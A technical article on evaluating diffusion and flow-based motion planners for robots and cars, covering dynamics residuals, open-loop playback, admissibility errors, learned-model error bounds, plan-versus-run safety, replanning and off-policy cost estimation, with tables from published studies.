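Another test, open-loop playback, starts the simulator in the plan's first state, applies all the planned actions in order without correction, and compares the result with the plan. Unlike V, the resulting gap depends on when the errors occur and whether they cancel. The table adds two variations on the point mass's plans. In one, the mass stands still until the last step and then jumps. In the other, the drift alternates between 0.01 metres too much and 0.01 metres too little.

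| Plan | V | Final position gap after playback |
|---|---|---|
| Jump in the first step | 0.41 | 4.51 m |
| Jump in the last step | 0.41 | 0.10 m |
| Drift in one direction | 0.0025 | 0.50 m |
| Alternating drift | 0.0025 | 0 m |

After the early jump, the real mass moves at 0.1 metres per second instead of 1, so the gap widens for the rest of the plan. The late jump comes at the end of the plan, so the gap has no time to widen.

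A planned path can look successful and still fail when executed. *PAD-TRO* (2025), which introduces a diffusion-based trajectory optimiser, shows a trial where the path planned by an earlier method, DRAX, reaches the goal. But over 100 randomised trials, DRAX's plans had a high dynamics error, while PAD-TRO's had none.

*Denoising as Projection* (2026) compares three ways of steering a diffusion model to follow a reference path. It reports the cost of the plan, the cost after playback and the dynamics error side by side, which makes such cases easy to spot. On one random path, the costs after playback were 3.88, 1.29 and 0.18, and the method with the lowest cost also had the lowest dynamics error. On a circular path, however, the method with the lowest dynamics error had a slightly higher playback cost than one of the others. Playback cost and dynamics error can therefore rank planners differently,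 so a test should include both.

Playback also needs a baseline, because even a genuine recording may not replay exactly. MuJoCo is deterministic, but small numerical differences between its versions build up until a replayed run no longer matches the original. Bouvier and colleagues therefore could not use the D4RL recordings and made their own. A tester should play back some recordings first and treat the gap between replay and recording as the smallest error the test can detect. If even the recordings diverge badly, as they may with a robot that falls easily, the tester can restart playback from the planned state every few steps.

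### Plans that contain only states

Neither residuals nor playback will work if the plan has no actions, but the tester can still check whether permitted actions could produce its states. Bouvier and colleagues measure this in two ways. Their statewise admissibility error is the distance from a planned state to the closest state that the system can reach in one step:

SAE(k) = min over a in A of ‖s(k) − f(s(k − 1), a)‖

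where A is the set of permitted actions, so the error also reflects the motors' limits. A plan that needs twice the available acceleration can have a residual of zero and still have a large statewise error.

The cumulative admissibility error (CAE) follows the plan from its first state. At each step, the tester picks the permitted action that brings the simulated system closest to the next planned state, and continues from where the system actually ends up. If x(k) are the states reached in this way, then:

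CAE = √(Σ ‖s(k) − x(k)‖²)

Bouvier and colleagues describe the CAE as the distance to the closest possible trajectory, but it can be larger than that distance because each action is chosen using only the next state. In the steady drift, an action changes the velocity first and the position one step later. The best action for the next state is therefore always zero acceleration, which keeps the velocity at the planned 1 metre per second. The mass never catches up with the planned positions, and the CAE is 2.07. If the mass instead accelerates for one step to 1.1 metres per second, it stays within 0.01 metres of the planned positions throughout. This trajectory is also possible, and its distance from the plan is only 0.71.

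#### Searching for the action

Finding the best action is easy for the point mass but hard for a robot in a simulator whose equations the tester can't see. Bouvier and colleagues search like this:

1. Simulate one step with each extreme combination of actions, such as every motor at its upper or lower limit.
2. Find the weighted mixture of the resulting states that lies closest to the planned state.
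3. Apply the same mixture of actions, simulate again and measure the remaining distance.
4. Repeat with a smaller range of actions, typically half the size, centred on the latest guess.

If the next state depends linearly on the actions, a mixture of actions produces exactly the same mixture of next states. This search was not precise enough for HalfCheetah, so the team refined its result by making random changes to the action and keeping those that helped. Neither method was precise enough for the quadcopter, a four-propeller drone, so the team used its knowledge of the propellers' inertia. The Unitree robots have 12 actions, which give 2¹² = 4,096 extreme combinations. No search reached the necessary precision in a reasonable time, so admissibility errors are not available for these robots.

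### Admissibility errors on simulated robots

Bouvier and colleagues generated 100 trajectories with each model and measured both errors. To correct the errors, they use projection, which works forward through a plan and replaces each state with the nearest one it estimates the robot can reach from the previous corrected state.

| Robot | Model generates | Projection | Statewise error | Cumulative error |
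|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | States | No | 0.11 | 1.7 |
| Hopper | States | Yes | 0.0085 | 0.48 |
| Hopper | States and actions | Yes | 0.00042 | 0.065 |
| Walker | States and actions | No | 0.31 | 3.9 |
| Walker | States and actions | Yes | 0.00054 | 0.35 |
| HalfCheetah | States and actions | No | 0.28 | 4.6 |
| HalfCheetah | States and actions | Yes | 0.0048 | 2.0 |
| Quadcopter | States | No | 0.26 | 0.96 |
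| Quadcopter | States | Yes | 0.00048 | 0.00049 |

Projection reduces the error on every robot, but the statewise and cumulative errors don't fall by the same factor. On Hopper's state-only plans, the statewise error fell by a factor of 13 and the cumulative error by a factor of 3.5. On HalfCheetah, another version of projection cut the statewise error by a further factor of 11, to 0.00044, but the cumulative error was still 2.1. The cumulative error covers 300 steps for Hopper and Walker and 200 for the other two robots.

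Part of each error may come from the search. The team tested it on trajectories from the simulator, which should have zero error. The cumulative error was 0.00095 on Hopper, 0.062 on Walker and 0.031 on HalfCheetah. Reaching 0.031 on HalfCheetah required a precision of about 5.5 × 10⁻¹² at each step, and an error of that size grew more than a billionfold in 200 steps.

A plan can obey the dynamics exactly and still make the robot fall. Two versions of the method have zero error by construction because they replace each planned state with the simulator's output. When the simulated Hopper followed their plans open loop, the version that uses the planned action unchanged had a survival rate of 13%. The version that first adjusts the action to come closer to the planned state had a rate of 72%. Both did worse than a state-only model with a statewise error of 0.0075, which had a rate of 88%. The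 first version also did much worse than the ordinary diffusion model without projection, which had a rate of 50%.

#### The quadruped test

Bouvier and colleagues also tested plans on a real Unitree GO2. Each plan consisted of 500 sets of target joint angles for a ten-second walk, and the robot followed it without replanning. A trial counted as a success if the robot crossed a line 3 metres ahead without leaving a marked corridor or starting to fall.

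| Model | Successes | Left the corridor | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDAT | 23 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Ordinary diffusion model | 10 of 30 | 16 of 30 | 4 of 30 |

DDAT did much better, but each model supplied only three plans, and the robot walked each plan ten times. Each model's 30 trials are therefore much better evidence of how reliably the robot could repeat those plans than of how often the model generates a good one.

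The result is also weak evidence that dynamic consistency itself helps. The robot received only the joint angles, so any mismatch between the planned states and actions could not affect it directly. DDAT's commands were often smoother, which may explain the difference. In simulation, both models had kept the GO2 upright every time, so their survival rates there were identical.

### Measures that need no simulator

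Without a simulator, a tester can still check whether a plan resembles the recordings closely enough to be believable. This is a weaker test, because the recordings may not include every manoeuvre the system can perform.

#### The restoration gap

Lee, Kim and Choi's 2023 method uses the diffusion model itself as the judge. It adds noise to a finished plan, lets the model remove the noise, and measures how far the restored plan is from the original. Averaged over several samples of noise, this distance is the restoration gap:

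gap(τ) = E[‖τ − restore(τ + σε)‖]

where τ is the plan, ε is random noise and σ is its strength. The idea is that the model will restore a feasible plan to something close to the original, but will pull an impossible one towards the motions it knows.

Lee and colleagues tested this on Diffuser's plans for the large Maze2D maze. Plans that passed through a wall had larger gaps than those that didn't. Plans with larger gaps also earned less reward when executed, and the gap tracked performance better than two scores borrowed from image generation.

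They also prove that a threshold on the gap can make it rare to flag a good plan or pass an impossible one. The proof assumes that the network's score, a rescaled version of the noise it predicts, has length at most C for every good plan and at least C + Δ for every impossible one. For a plan of 400 steps with six numbers per step, keeping both error rates to 2% requires Δ to be at least about 200 / σ. The theorem therefore assumes that the scores for good and impossible plans already differ greatly in length, and whether they do is much of what a tester wants to find out. If the model has learned to treat a particular wall crossing as normal, it will restore the crossing faithfully and the gap will be small.

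Lee and colleagues also trained a network to predict the gap and used it to guide Diffuser towards plans with smaller predicted values, which raised Diffuser's score in the large maze from 123.5 to 135.4. But as they gave the planner more computation, scores fell unless they added a penalty that stopped it from exploiting the predictor's errors. If a planner has been guided to minimise a measure, it needs to be tested with a different one.

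#### SAGE

SAGE, the method that Yuan Lu and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026, is closer to a residual. It replaces the simulator with two networks trained on the recordings. An encoder turns each state s into a list of 256 numbers, z, that makes future states easy to predict. A second network, g, then predicts the next z from the current z and action. The energy of a plan is its average prediction error over the first K steps:

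E = (1/K) × Σ ‖g(z(k), a(k)) − z(k + 1)‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences and k runs from 0 to K − 1. With K set to 10, the planner discards the fifth of its candidates with the highest energy. It then picks the plan with the highest value of J − 0.1E, where J is the planner's usual score. If the plan has no actions, an inverse dynamics model supplies them.

To check that energy responds to bad dynamics, the team shuffled the actions within a short window of recorded trajectories. Each action was still realistic but no longer matched the states around it. Energy rose sharply inside the window and stayed normal outside it. The team measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen corrupted step has higher energy than a randomly chosen genuine one. Chance would give 0.5, and the AUROC was between 0.94 and 0.99 on the four groups of tasks.

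A related test compared SAGE with simpler models that predict the next state directly, using single transitions with actions swapped between them:

| Tasks | Linear model | Ordinary neural network | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo locomotion | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Maze2D | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Kitchen | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| AntMaze | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

A linear model does as well as SAGE in Maze2D, where the motion is simple, so a tester may not need anything more complex there. SAGE has a clear advantage in Kitchen and AntMaze. These results come from pairing real states with the wrong actions, which usually creates a large mismatch, so they don't show whether energy would reveal a drift of 1 centimetre per step.

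Averaging can also hide a fault. Yuan Lu and colleagues found that performance could drop when K was 20 or more, partly because a brief impossible stretch then has little effect on the average. With K at 10, the energy covers less than a third of the planner's 32-step plans. To check a whole plan, a tester would have to calculate the energy at every step and look at the largest values.

On 18 D4RL tasks, with 500 episodes each, SAGE raised the average score of a strong planner from 95.6 to 97.7 (95% confidence interval for the gain: 1.4 to 2.8). The largest gain was in one version of Kitchen, from 90.0 to 96.6. In Maze2D the average rose from 161.6 to 163.1, a gain that could be due to chance. The intervals reflect variation between episodes but not between separately trained models. The scores measure return, so they show that avoiding high-energy plans helps, but not how many impossible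 plans remained.

### What a learned dynamics model can miss

A tester without a simulator can also train an ordinary dynamics model on the recordings and use it to calculate residuals. But the model may be wrong in the same situations as the planner. Suppose the mass steers around a solid pillar in every recording. A model trained on these recordings has no examples of a collision, so it may predict that the mass passes straight through the pillar. A plan that goes through the pillar would then have a residual of almost zero.

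Contact with the ground is also hard to learn, because forces change abruptly when a foot lands and a network tends to smooth out the change. Other effects depend on conditions the recordings leave out, such as motor temperature or tyre wear.

The effect of a model's errors depends partly on their size. Huang and colleagues trained a dynamics model for Hopper on smaller and smaller fractions of the data and used it in SAD-Flower. With only 1% of the data, V was still 0.01 and the plans had no safety violations. With 0.1%, V rose to 0.02 and the plans exceeded the height limit by 0.07. With 0.01%, V was 0.04. When they added noise to the learned dynamics for Maze2D, small amounts did little harm, but larger amounts made the plans jitter and eventually break the constraints.

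The tester should also score plans with a different model from the one the planner uses. If a planner corrects its plans with a learned model and the tester measures residuals with that same model, the plans will score well even where the model is wrong.

#### How fast the errors can grow

Huang and colleagues give a bound on how far a learned model's predictions can stray from reality. Let f* be the true dynamics and f the learned model, and suppose the model's error in a single step is never more than ζ. The bound also needs the model's Lipschitz constant L, the most by which one step can multiply the distance between two states under the same action:

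‖f(s, a) − f(s′, a)‖ ≤ L × ‖s − s′‖

Both trajectories start from the same state and use the same actions. Let e(k) be the distance between the true state s*(k) and the predicted state s(k). Adding and subtracting f(s*(k − 1), a(k − 1)) splits this distance into two parts. One is the model's error at the true state, which is at most ζ. The other is the effect of having started the step from the wrong place, which is at most L × e(k − 1). So:

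e(k) ≤ ζ + L × e(k − 1)

Since e(0) = 0, repeating this k times gives:

e(k) ≤ ζ × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1))

The same argument applies when the plan doesn't follow the learned model exactly. If the plan's residuals under that model have norm at most ρ, replacing ζ with ρ + ζ in the bound limits the gap between the plan and the states the real system reaches when it executes the plan's actions. Reporting only ρ leaves out the error from the learned model.

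With ζ = 0.01 and 50 steps, the bound depends heavily on L:

| L | Bound after 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 1.05 | 2.1 |
| 1.1 | 11.6 |

Old errors shrink if L is below 1, and the bound never exceeds ζ / (1 − L), but they grow if L is above 1. An L slightly above 1.1 is enough to produce the billionfold growth that Bouvier and colleagues saw on HalfCheetah.

The bound covers the worst case, so the actual gap may be much smaller. The point mass has an L of about 1.051, because an error in velocity adds to the error in position at every step. For the steady drift, this gives a bound of 2.18, more than four times the actual gap of 0.5.

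The guarantee also depends on knowing ζ. The largest error on held-out recordings is only an estimate, and it may be far too low in places the recordings don't cover, which is where a bad plan is likely to go. Contact also makes the bound too loose to use, because a model that reproduces it accurately has an enormous L. If a foot just touches the ground in one trajectory and just misses it in the other, a millimetre's difference in height can become a large difference in velocity one step later.

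## Whether a safe plan stays safe when it is executed

A safety check on a plan compares the planned states with the forbidden region. The machine's actions may take it to other states, so the check applies only as far as the machine follows the plan. A plan that ignores the system's dynamics can pass the check and still lead to a crash.

How closely the machine has to follow depends on how much room the plan leaves. Because h is the signed distance to the boundary of the forbidden region, moving a point by some distance cannot change h by more than that distance. If s(k) is the planned position at step k and x(k) is the position the machine reaches, then:

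h(x(k)) ≤ h(s(k)) + ‖x(k) − s(k)‖

The machine is certain to be outside the forbidden region at step k if its planned position at that step is farther from the region than from the machine's actual position. The point mass's swerve with weak actions does not meet this condition. At second 4, the planned position is 80 centimetres clear of the pillar, but the mass is a metre away from that position and inside the pillar.

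A tester can play back a sample of plans and compare the largest gap between planned and executed motion with the smallest planned clearance. If the gaps reach 30 centimetres, a planned clearance of 10 centimetres is not enough. *SCOPE* (2026), which plans robot paths through unknown space, likewise guarantees safety only while the executed motion stays inside the region that the planner certified.

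### Four combinations of plan and run

To find out how often safe plans lead to unsafe runs, a tester has to record the safety of both. Each run then belongs in one of four cells:

| | Run safe | Run unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Plan safe | The machine stays closer to the plan than the plan's clearance, or never gets as far as the hazard | The planned states don't follow from the actions, an actuator falls short, an obstacle moves, or the violation happens between two planned steps |
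| Plan unsafe | A controller, a safety filter or a later plan changes the motion in time, or an error happens to carry the machine away from the hazard | The planner chose a path through the forbidden region and the machine followed it |

A run with replanning belongs in the top row only if all its plans were safe. The top right cell matters most because a tester who checks only plans will miss every run in it.

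Jang, Ancha and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Sampling Dynamics with Execution Dynamics*, report the safety of plans and runs separately. In one test, Hopper, the one-legged robot, has to keep its torso below 1.5 metres. Each planner made 100 runs and replanned throughout. Three of the planners, SafeDiffuser, SafeFM and SafeFlowMatcher, push planned states back inside the limit while generating a plan. All their plans were safe, but most of their runs were not:

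| Planner | Runs with safe plans | Runs with a violation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeFM | 100% | 60% | 25.6 |
| SafeDiffuser | 100% | 85% | 16.6 |
| SafeFlowMatcher | 100% | 99% | 13.5 |
| SafeStreamingFlow | 100% | 0% | 51.4 |

(The paper's text gives a range of 46–85% for the first three, which doesn't match its own table.)

SafeStreamingFlow, the paper's own method, generates only the next state. In its navigation tests, a controller chooses an action to move towards that state, and a filter changes the action only as much as needed for a model of the machine to predict safe states. The planner then continues from the state the machine has reached. In the largest Maze2D maze, the filter sometimes found no safe action, and 2–3% of runs contained a violation. In a simulated warehouse, SafeStreamingFlow's only violation in 100 closed-loop runs came after the plan had ended, so a tester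 should keep recording until the machine has stopped.

A planner can avoid violations without reaching the goal. On a simulated racing track, SafeFM had no violations but never reached the goal, because its waypoints were scattered instead of following the track. SafeStreamingFlow had violations in 20% of its runs and reached the goal safely in 73%. In the largest maze, by contrast, SafeDiffuser reached the goal in 69% of its runs but did so without a violation in only 13%.

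### Why more candidates can make a planner less safe

A planner that chooses among many candidates can favour plans the machine cannot follow. Balim and colleagues studied this with MPDiffuser, their planner that filters candidates by predicted cost. It combines two diffusion models trained on the recordings: a planner model that generates states and actions together, and a dynamics model that generates only the states, given the actions. In each round of denoising, the dynamics model adjusts the states to fit the actions, and the planner model then adjusts both to suit the task.

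The aim is to sample plans from this distribution:

q(τ) ∝ p_plan(τ) × p_dyn(τ)^λ

where p_plan is the probability of trajectory τ under the planner model, p_dyn measures how likely its transitions are under the system's dynamics, and λ sets the weight of the dynamics. A plan needs a high value of both to be likely. The formula comes from making the transitions as likely as possible while limiting how far the distribution moves from the planner model's. The alternating updates only approximate it, and Balim and colleagues offer no formal guarantee.

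#### The pendulum experiment

The task is to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there while keeping its angular velocity below 6.5 radians per second (the paper gives the unit as metres per second). The recordings come from two agents that learned by trial and error. One often broke the limit, and the other, which contributed 300 trajectories, had been heavily penalised for breaking it.

Balim and colleagues compared MPDiffuser with its planner model alone, which ranks candidates without any correction for dynamics, and with SafeDiffuser. A run succeeded if the pendulum settled upright without breaking the limit. The table gives success rates in per cent:

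| Candidates per decision | Planner model alone | SafeDiffuser | MPDiffuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 49 | 69 |
| 4 | 89 | 62 | 84 |
| 8 | 91 | 47 | 93 |
| 16 | 88 | 42 | 93 |
| 32 | 74 | 46 | 92 |
| 64 | 66 | 45 | 91 |

With up to eight candidates, the planner model did about as well as MPDiffuser. With 64, it lost most of the gain from ranking. Balim and colleagues explain that a larger batch is more likely to include an impossible plan that appears to have a high return. If 1% of plans are like this and the ranker always ranks them first, it will choose one in about 8% of decisions with eight candidates and 47% with 64.

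The states SafeDiffuser plans respect the limit, but SafeDiffuser had the lowest success rate at every batch size. The figures don't show how many of its failures were violations, because a run also counted as a failure if the pendulum never settled.

Balim and colleagues found a similar problem when they halved the torque range of one ankle in Walker2d to simulate a fault. MPDiffuser's return fell from 77.6 to 58.6 with a single candidate, and to 51.0 when it chose the best of 64. The ranker had learned which plans earned a high return on the undamaged robot, so it favoured plans that the damaged one could not carry out.

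In another test, a simulated car followed plans through a U-shaped maze open loop, so no later plan could correct an earlier one. MPDiffuser ended close to the goal in 95.3% of runs, Diffuser in 68.8% and Decision Diffuser in 42.2%. But a plan with consistent dynamics can still fail at its task. When a robot arm had to pick and place a block, an earlier planner called D-MPC had about the same state error as MPDiffuser but succeeded in only 60% of runs, compared with 75% for MPDiffuser.

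#### Benchmark and robot results

MPDiffuser's average normalised cost was below the limit of 1 on each of seven DSRL tasks, and its average return across them was 0.72. CDT had almost the same average return, 0.71, but exceeded the cost limit on three of the tasks. Behaviour cloning on only the safe trajectories had an average return of 0.50 and exceeded the limit on one task.

Four of MPDiffuser's seven costs were between 0.85 and 0.94. These are again averages over three budgets, so MPDiffuser may have exceeded the tightest budget on some tasks. Balim and colleagues also tuned several settings separately for each task. If they used trial runs for this, someone who has only recordings should expect worse results.

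They then trained planners for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, on 5,000 simulated runs. The robot incurs a cost when its torso tilts by more than about 18 degrees, and its budget is 10. Returns are relative to the average in the recordings, and the simulation results cover 1,250 trials:

| Planner | Return | Normalised cost |
|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 74.7 | 1.54 |
| Decision Diffuser | 84.9 | 1.58 |
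| Planner model alone | 94.7 | 1.05 |
| MPDiffuser | 94.8 | 0.91 |

Adding the dynamics model lowered the cost per run slightly, from about 10.5 to 9, which brought it under budget. The return did not change.

The real robot was told to walk at 0.5 metres per second. It walked at 0.55 under MPDiffuser and at 0.74 under a policy trained by trial and error, according to a small network that estimated speed from the joints. The test shows that the planner can run on the robot's own computer, but it is weak evidence about safety. Neither controller violated a safety constraint, and the robot could compute only one candidate plan at a time, so the test didn't involve ranking.

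### What replanning can and cannot repair

An obvious objection is that this doesn't matter if the machine replans often enough, because it executes only the start of each plan and errors further on never affect it. Huang and colleagues' tests on Walker2d seem to support this, since Diffuser had the largest dynamics error of the four planners compared but its return was above the upper reference.

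Replanning corrects accumulated drift. The robot in *An Open-Source, Reproducible Tensegrity Robot that can Navigate Among Obstacles* (2025) moves slightly differently from its simulation, and the differences add up over a long path, so the planner computes a new path after each movement. The planner in *State-Covering Trajectory Stitching for Diffusion Planners* also replans, in case it has set a subgoal that the robot cannot reach. It performed similarly without replanning in that paper's tests, so a planner whose plans are feasible may need to replan less.

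But replanning can respond to an error only after the error has changed the machine's state. Suppose the point mass replans every second, and each plan includes the swerve but has actions too weak to produce it. At second 3, the mass is at (3, 0) as planned, but its sideways speed is 1 metre per second instead of 2. The new plan starts from the actual speed, but that speed already fixes the next position at (5, 1), inside the pillar. To avoid the pillar, the planner needed to choose a different action at second 2, when the run still matched the plan.

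A run can earn a high return despite such a failure, because a robot that stumbles and recovers keeps earning reward, whereas a collision cannot be undone. In the Hopper test, SafeDiffuser, SafeFM and SafeFlowMatcher all replanned from the true state, but most of their runs still broke the height limit.

Replanning can also fail when it is most needed. The tensegrity robot's planner sometimes finds no valid path, often because the robot is close to an obstacle or its position estimate is wrong. The robot then keeps following its last valid plan.

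#### Fresh plans bring fresh errors

Each time a planner replans, it can make a new error. In 2024, Feng, Gu and colleagues, in *Resisting Stochastic Risks in Diffusion Planners with the Trajectory Aggregation Tree*, showed 64 Diffuser plans for a maze, five of which went through walls. They also found that replanning introduced new impossible stretches partway through a run. If 5 in 64 plans are bad and errors are independent, ten successive plans have a 56% chance of including at least one bad plan, though a bad plan does harm only if the machine executes the bad part.

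Their remedy merges similar states from old and new plans into a tree and follows the branch with the most support, so a single odd plan has little influence. It raised Diffuser's score from 123.0 to 133.4 in the large Maze2D maze and from 74.3 to 82.6 on the Hopper medium data. These scores measure returns, not how many violations the remedy prevented.

Feng and colleagues' theory assumes that each plan is more likely to be good than bad and that errors are independent. With five plans and a 10% error rate, the chance that at least three are wrong is below 1%. But where the model gets 60% of its plans wrong, that chance rises to 68%, so a majority vote is wrong more often than a single plan. A tester should therefore look for places where the planner fails repeatedly, which an average error rate can hide.

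#### Measuring recovery

*ExecDiffuser* (Pei, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much replanning can recover after a poor choice by a driving planner that generates up to eight candidate plans and commits to one. A simulated car followed the chosen plan for between 0.5 and 4 seconds, and then the same full planner took over for the rest of an eight-second window. The initial choice was made either by a selector trained to imitate human driving or by the paper's own selector, which also uses evidence such as predicted collisions and route progress.

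The car counted as recovered if the last three seconds were free of collisions and emergency manoeuvres and it was making progress again at a safe distance from other traffic. Each row covers the same set of degraded situations for both selectors:

| Time before replanning | Recovery after the imitation selector's choice | Recovery after the new selector's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 84.7% | 87.8% |
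| 1 s | 82.9% | 88.3% |
| 2 s | 79.8% | 87.1% |
| 4 s | 75.4% | 85.9% |

Some decline is unsurprising, because after four seconds on the initial plan the car has only one second left before the final three begin. But recovery fell by 9.3 percentage points after the imitation selector's choice and only 1.9 after the other, so much of the decline came from the initial choice. Even replanning after half a second failed to recover in more than 12% of these situations.

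Pei and colleagues also ran every candidate from the same simulator state, which shows whether there was a better one than the chosen plan. As in the pendulum experiment, improving the candidates led to a slightly worse choice. With the imitation selector unchanged, the average score of the best candidate rose from 90.33 to 91.36, while the average score of the chosen one fell from 89.82 to 89.64.

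Simulated tests can also make replanning look faster than it is, because the simulator usually pauses while the planner computes. In Jang and colleagues' Hopper test, each action lasted 8 milliseconds, but SafeDiffuser took about a second to compute one. A real robot would have gone through more than 120 actions in that time. SafeStreamingFlow needed about 7 milliseconds.

### Certifying the motion instead of the waypoints

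Another approach is to work out how the machine would follow the plan, and check that motion. Ku and Lyu (2026), in *PC-Diffuser*, do this for a driving planner that produces waypoints, the positions a car should pass through. At each round of denoising, PC-Diffuser:

1. Takes the planner's current estimate of the finished plan.
2. Uses a tracking controller to calculate the steering and acceleration needed to follow it.
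3. Keeps the steering but lowers the speed if the car would approach another vehicle too fast.
4. Applies these controls to a bicycle model, a simple model of how a car moves when it steers.
5. Puts the resulting motion back into the denoising process in place of the original estimate.

The speed rule uses the clearance d, which is the distance between the two vehicles minus a safety margin. The clearance may not shrink faster than a limit that depends on its current size:

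rate of change of d ≥ −α(d)

where α(d) is zero when d is zero and grows with d. If α(d) is d/2 per second, the car may close a 10-metre gap at up to 5 metres per second but a 2-metre gap at only 1. Changing only the speed keeps the car on the path the planner chose, whereas a filter that also steers could send it into the next lane.

Ku and Lyu prove that a permitted speed always exists, because the car can choose zero. The proof places no limit on how quickly the car can change speed, so reaching a permitted speed may require harder braking than the brakes can deliver. The proof also covers only the car's own motion, so it doesn't rule out another vehicle hitting the car. In practice, their optimiser can relax the speed rule.

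#### Results on nuPlan

The main test used 68 scenarios in which the original planner had always collided. They came from nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded city driving. A serious at-fault collision reduces a scenario's composite score to zero.

| Method | Collision rate | Composite score |
|---|---|---|
| Original planner | 100% | 0.00 |
| Steering away from other vehicles during denoising | 74.29% | 0.15 |
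| SafeDiffuser, best of three versions | 78.57% | 0.15 |
| Constrained optimisation of the controls | 79.29% | 0.10 |
| PC-Diffuser | 10.29% | 0.59 |

PC-Diffuser's rate corresponds to 7 of the 68 scenarios. The other methods' rates fit a total of 70 scenarios better than 68, so the sets of scenarios may have differed slightly, but a difference that small cannot explain the gap between PC-Diffuser's rate and theirs.

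Testing only on scenarios where the original planner collided guarantees that planner the worst possible result and cannot reveal new collisions in other scenarios, so results on the full benchmark are important. The composite score rose from 0.83 to 0.88 on the standard set and from 0.69 to 0.78 on a harder one. The chosen scenarios make up about 7% of the standard set. If all scenarios count equally, raising their score from 0 to 0.59 accounts for about 0.04 of the 0.05 gain on that set, so the average score on the remaining scenarios hardly changed.

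To test the value of the vehicle model, Ku and Lyu also replaced the tracking controller with a method that moves the car along the same path at a safe speed but ignores how a car actually moves. The collision rate roughly doubled to 21.32%, and the composite score fell to 0.30. Applying the correction only once, at the end of denoising, gave a collision rate of 16.91%.

PC-Diffuser takes five times as long as the original planner and produces about two plans per second, so a car moving at 15 metres per second travels about 7.5 metres between plans. Ku and Lyu attribute the remaining collisions to the simulation's other cars, which sometimes crowd the vehicle from all sides. A tester could check this by searching each of the seven scenarios for a manoeuvre that avoids the collision.

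### When no trial run is possible

When a planner is too dangerous to try out and there is no good simulator, the tester has to estimate its cost from recordings of other policies. This is called off-policy evaluation.

The classic method reweights the recorded runs. If the recorded policy μ chose action a in state s with probability μ(a|s), and the new policy π would choose it with probability π(a|s), then each run gets the weight:

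w = π(a(0)|s(0)) / μ(a(0)|s(0)) × … × π(a(T)|s(T)) / μ(a(T)|s(T))

The weighted average of the recorded costs estimates the new policy's cost. Suppose the recorded policy chose between two actions at each step by tossing a coin, and the new one always takes the first. On average, only one ten-step run in 1,024 matches the new policy, and it gets a weight of 1,024. After 100 steps, practically no recorded run matches. The tester also needs to know μ or estimate it from the recordings. If the recordings contain no violations, as with the robot whose operator always stepped in, the estimate is zero for any planner.

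#### Why learned estimates are too low

A tester can instead train a model to predict future cost. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) explains why its predictions tend to be too low even if its errors average zero. The cause is the same selection effect that makes a planner overrate the plans it picks, here applied to actions with a low predicted cost:

E[min Q̂(s, a)] ≤ min E[Q̂(s, a)]

where Q̂ is the predicted future cost and the minimum is over actions. For example, suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each prediction is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. The lower prediction is 8 three-quarters of the time and 12 otherwise, so it averages 9. With 16 actions the average is almost exactly 8. Li and Kooij (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, also list biased cost estimates among the reasons why safe-learning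 methods break their constraints.

*Don't Trade Off Safety* trains several cost models and judges safety by an upper confidence bound, which is higher where the models' predictions differ more. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) deliberately raises the predicted cost of unsafe actions and of actions that the recordings don't cover. Both are sensible ways to train a cautious policy, but a tester shouldn't report either figure as the expected cost. Several models can also make similar predictions that are all wrong if the danger is missing from their training data.

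*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls off-policy evaluation highly unstable and avoids it during training. Avoiding it may produce a better policy, but the tester has no estimate of the policy's cost.

#### Simulating the policy with a learned model

Recent methods generate runs that the new policy might produce. *STITCH-OPE* (2025) steers a diffusion model trained on the recordings towards actions the new policy would take. It also steers the model away from actions the old policy favoured, because the generated runs would otherwise stay too close to the recorded behaviour. It builds long runs by joining short ones, which, under the paper's assumptions, reduces the variance exponentially compared with generating a long run whole.

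The steering uses the gradient of the new policy's action probabilities. A planner that samples candidates and picks one doesn't supply this gradient directly, so a tester would first need to approximate it. Lower variance also doesn't help if the recordings leave out the hazard.

For robots with cameras, the learned model may generate video, which can make a policy look better than it is. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared generated outcomes with those in a physics simulator for four policies on three two-armed tasks, each with an easy and a hard setting. Earlier models sometimes showed a successful grasp when the robot had failed. The line fitted to their results would predict a success rate of nearly 9% for a policy that never succeeds. Training the model to follow the robot's actions more faithfully cut the average error from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points. An error of that size may be small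 enough to rank policies, but it is too large to show that fewer than 1% of runs end in a collision.

A tester needs a generated run to end in the same success or failure as the real one would, a property that *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to judge robot policies, calls outcome preservation. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) measures agreement mainly by the correlation between predicted and real success rates, but a high correlation is not enough for safety. If a model halves every policy's collision rate, its predicted rates correlate perfectly with the real ones, yet a tester relying on it would pass a policy that collides twice as often as allowed.

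The tester should therefore try the estimator on policies whose true costs are known, such as those that produced the recordings, and check how often it underestimates them. This test is lenient, because a new planner is likely to visit states that the recordings cover less well.

If the estimate is good enough to justify a cautious trial, a safety monitor can stop the machine when it enters unfamiliar states, but it may stop it too often. In a robot-arm experiment in *When World Models Lie* (2026), the monitor UNISafe, which treats every unfamiliar state as unsafe, had the lowest failure rate, but it intervened so often that the robot frequently stalled before finishing the task.

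## What enforcing one requirement does to the others

If a planner keeps proposing plans that enter a forbidden region, a developer can add a correction that moves them out. But the correction can make the plan inconsistent. For example, moving the point mass's planned positions off the pillar makes the plan pass a safety check, but the planned accelerations no longer produce those positions. The correction can also lower return, especially if the return came from the forbidden behaviour.

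Huang and colleagues compared several corrections in the large Maze2D maze. They added two obstacles that don't appear in the recordings and leave a free route to the goal. In the table, the safety violation is the greatest depth a plan reaches inside an obstacle, and V is the dynamics error.

| Planner | Correction | Safety violation | V | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | None | 0.43 | 0.06 | 1.40 |
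| Truncation | Moves each forbidden value to the limit | 0.10 | 0.06 | 1.39 |
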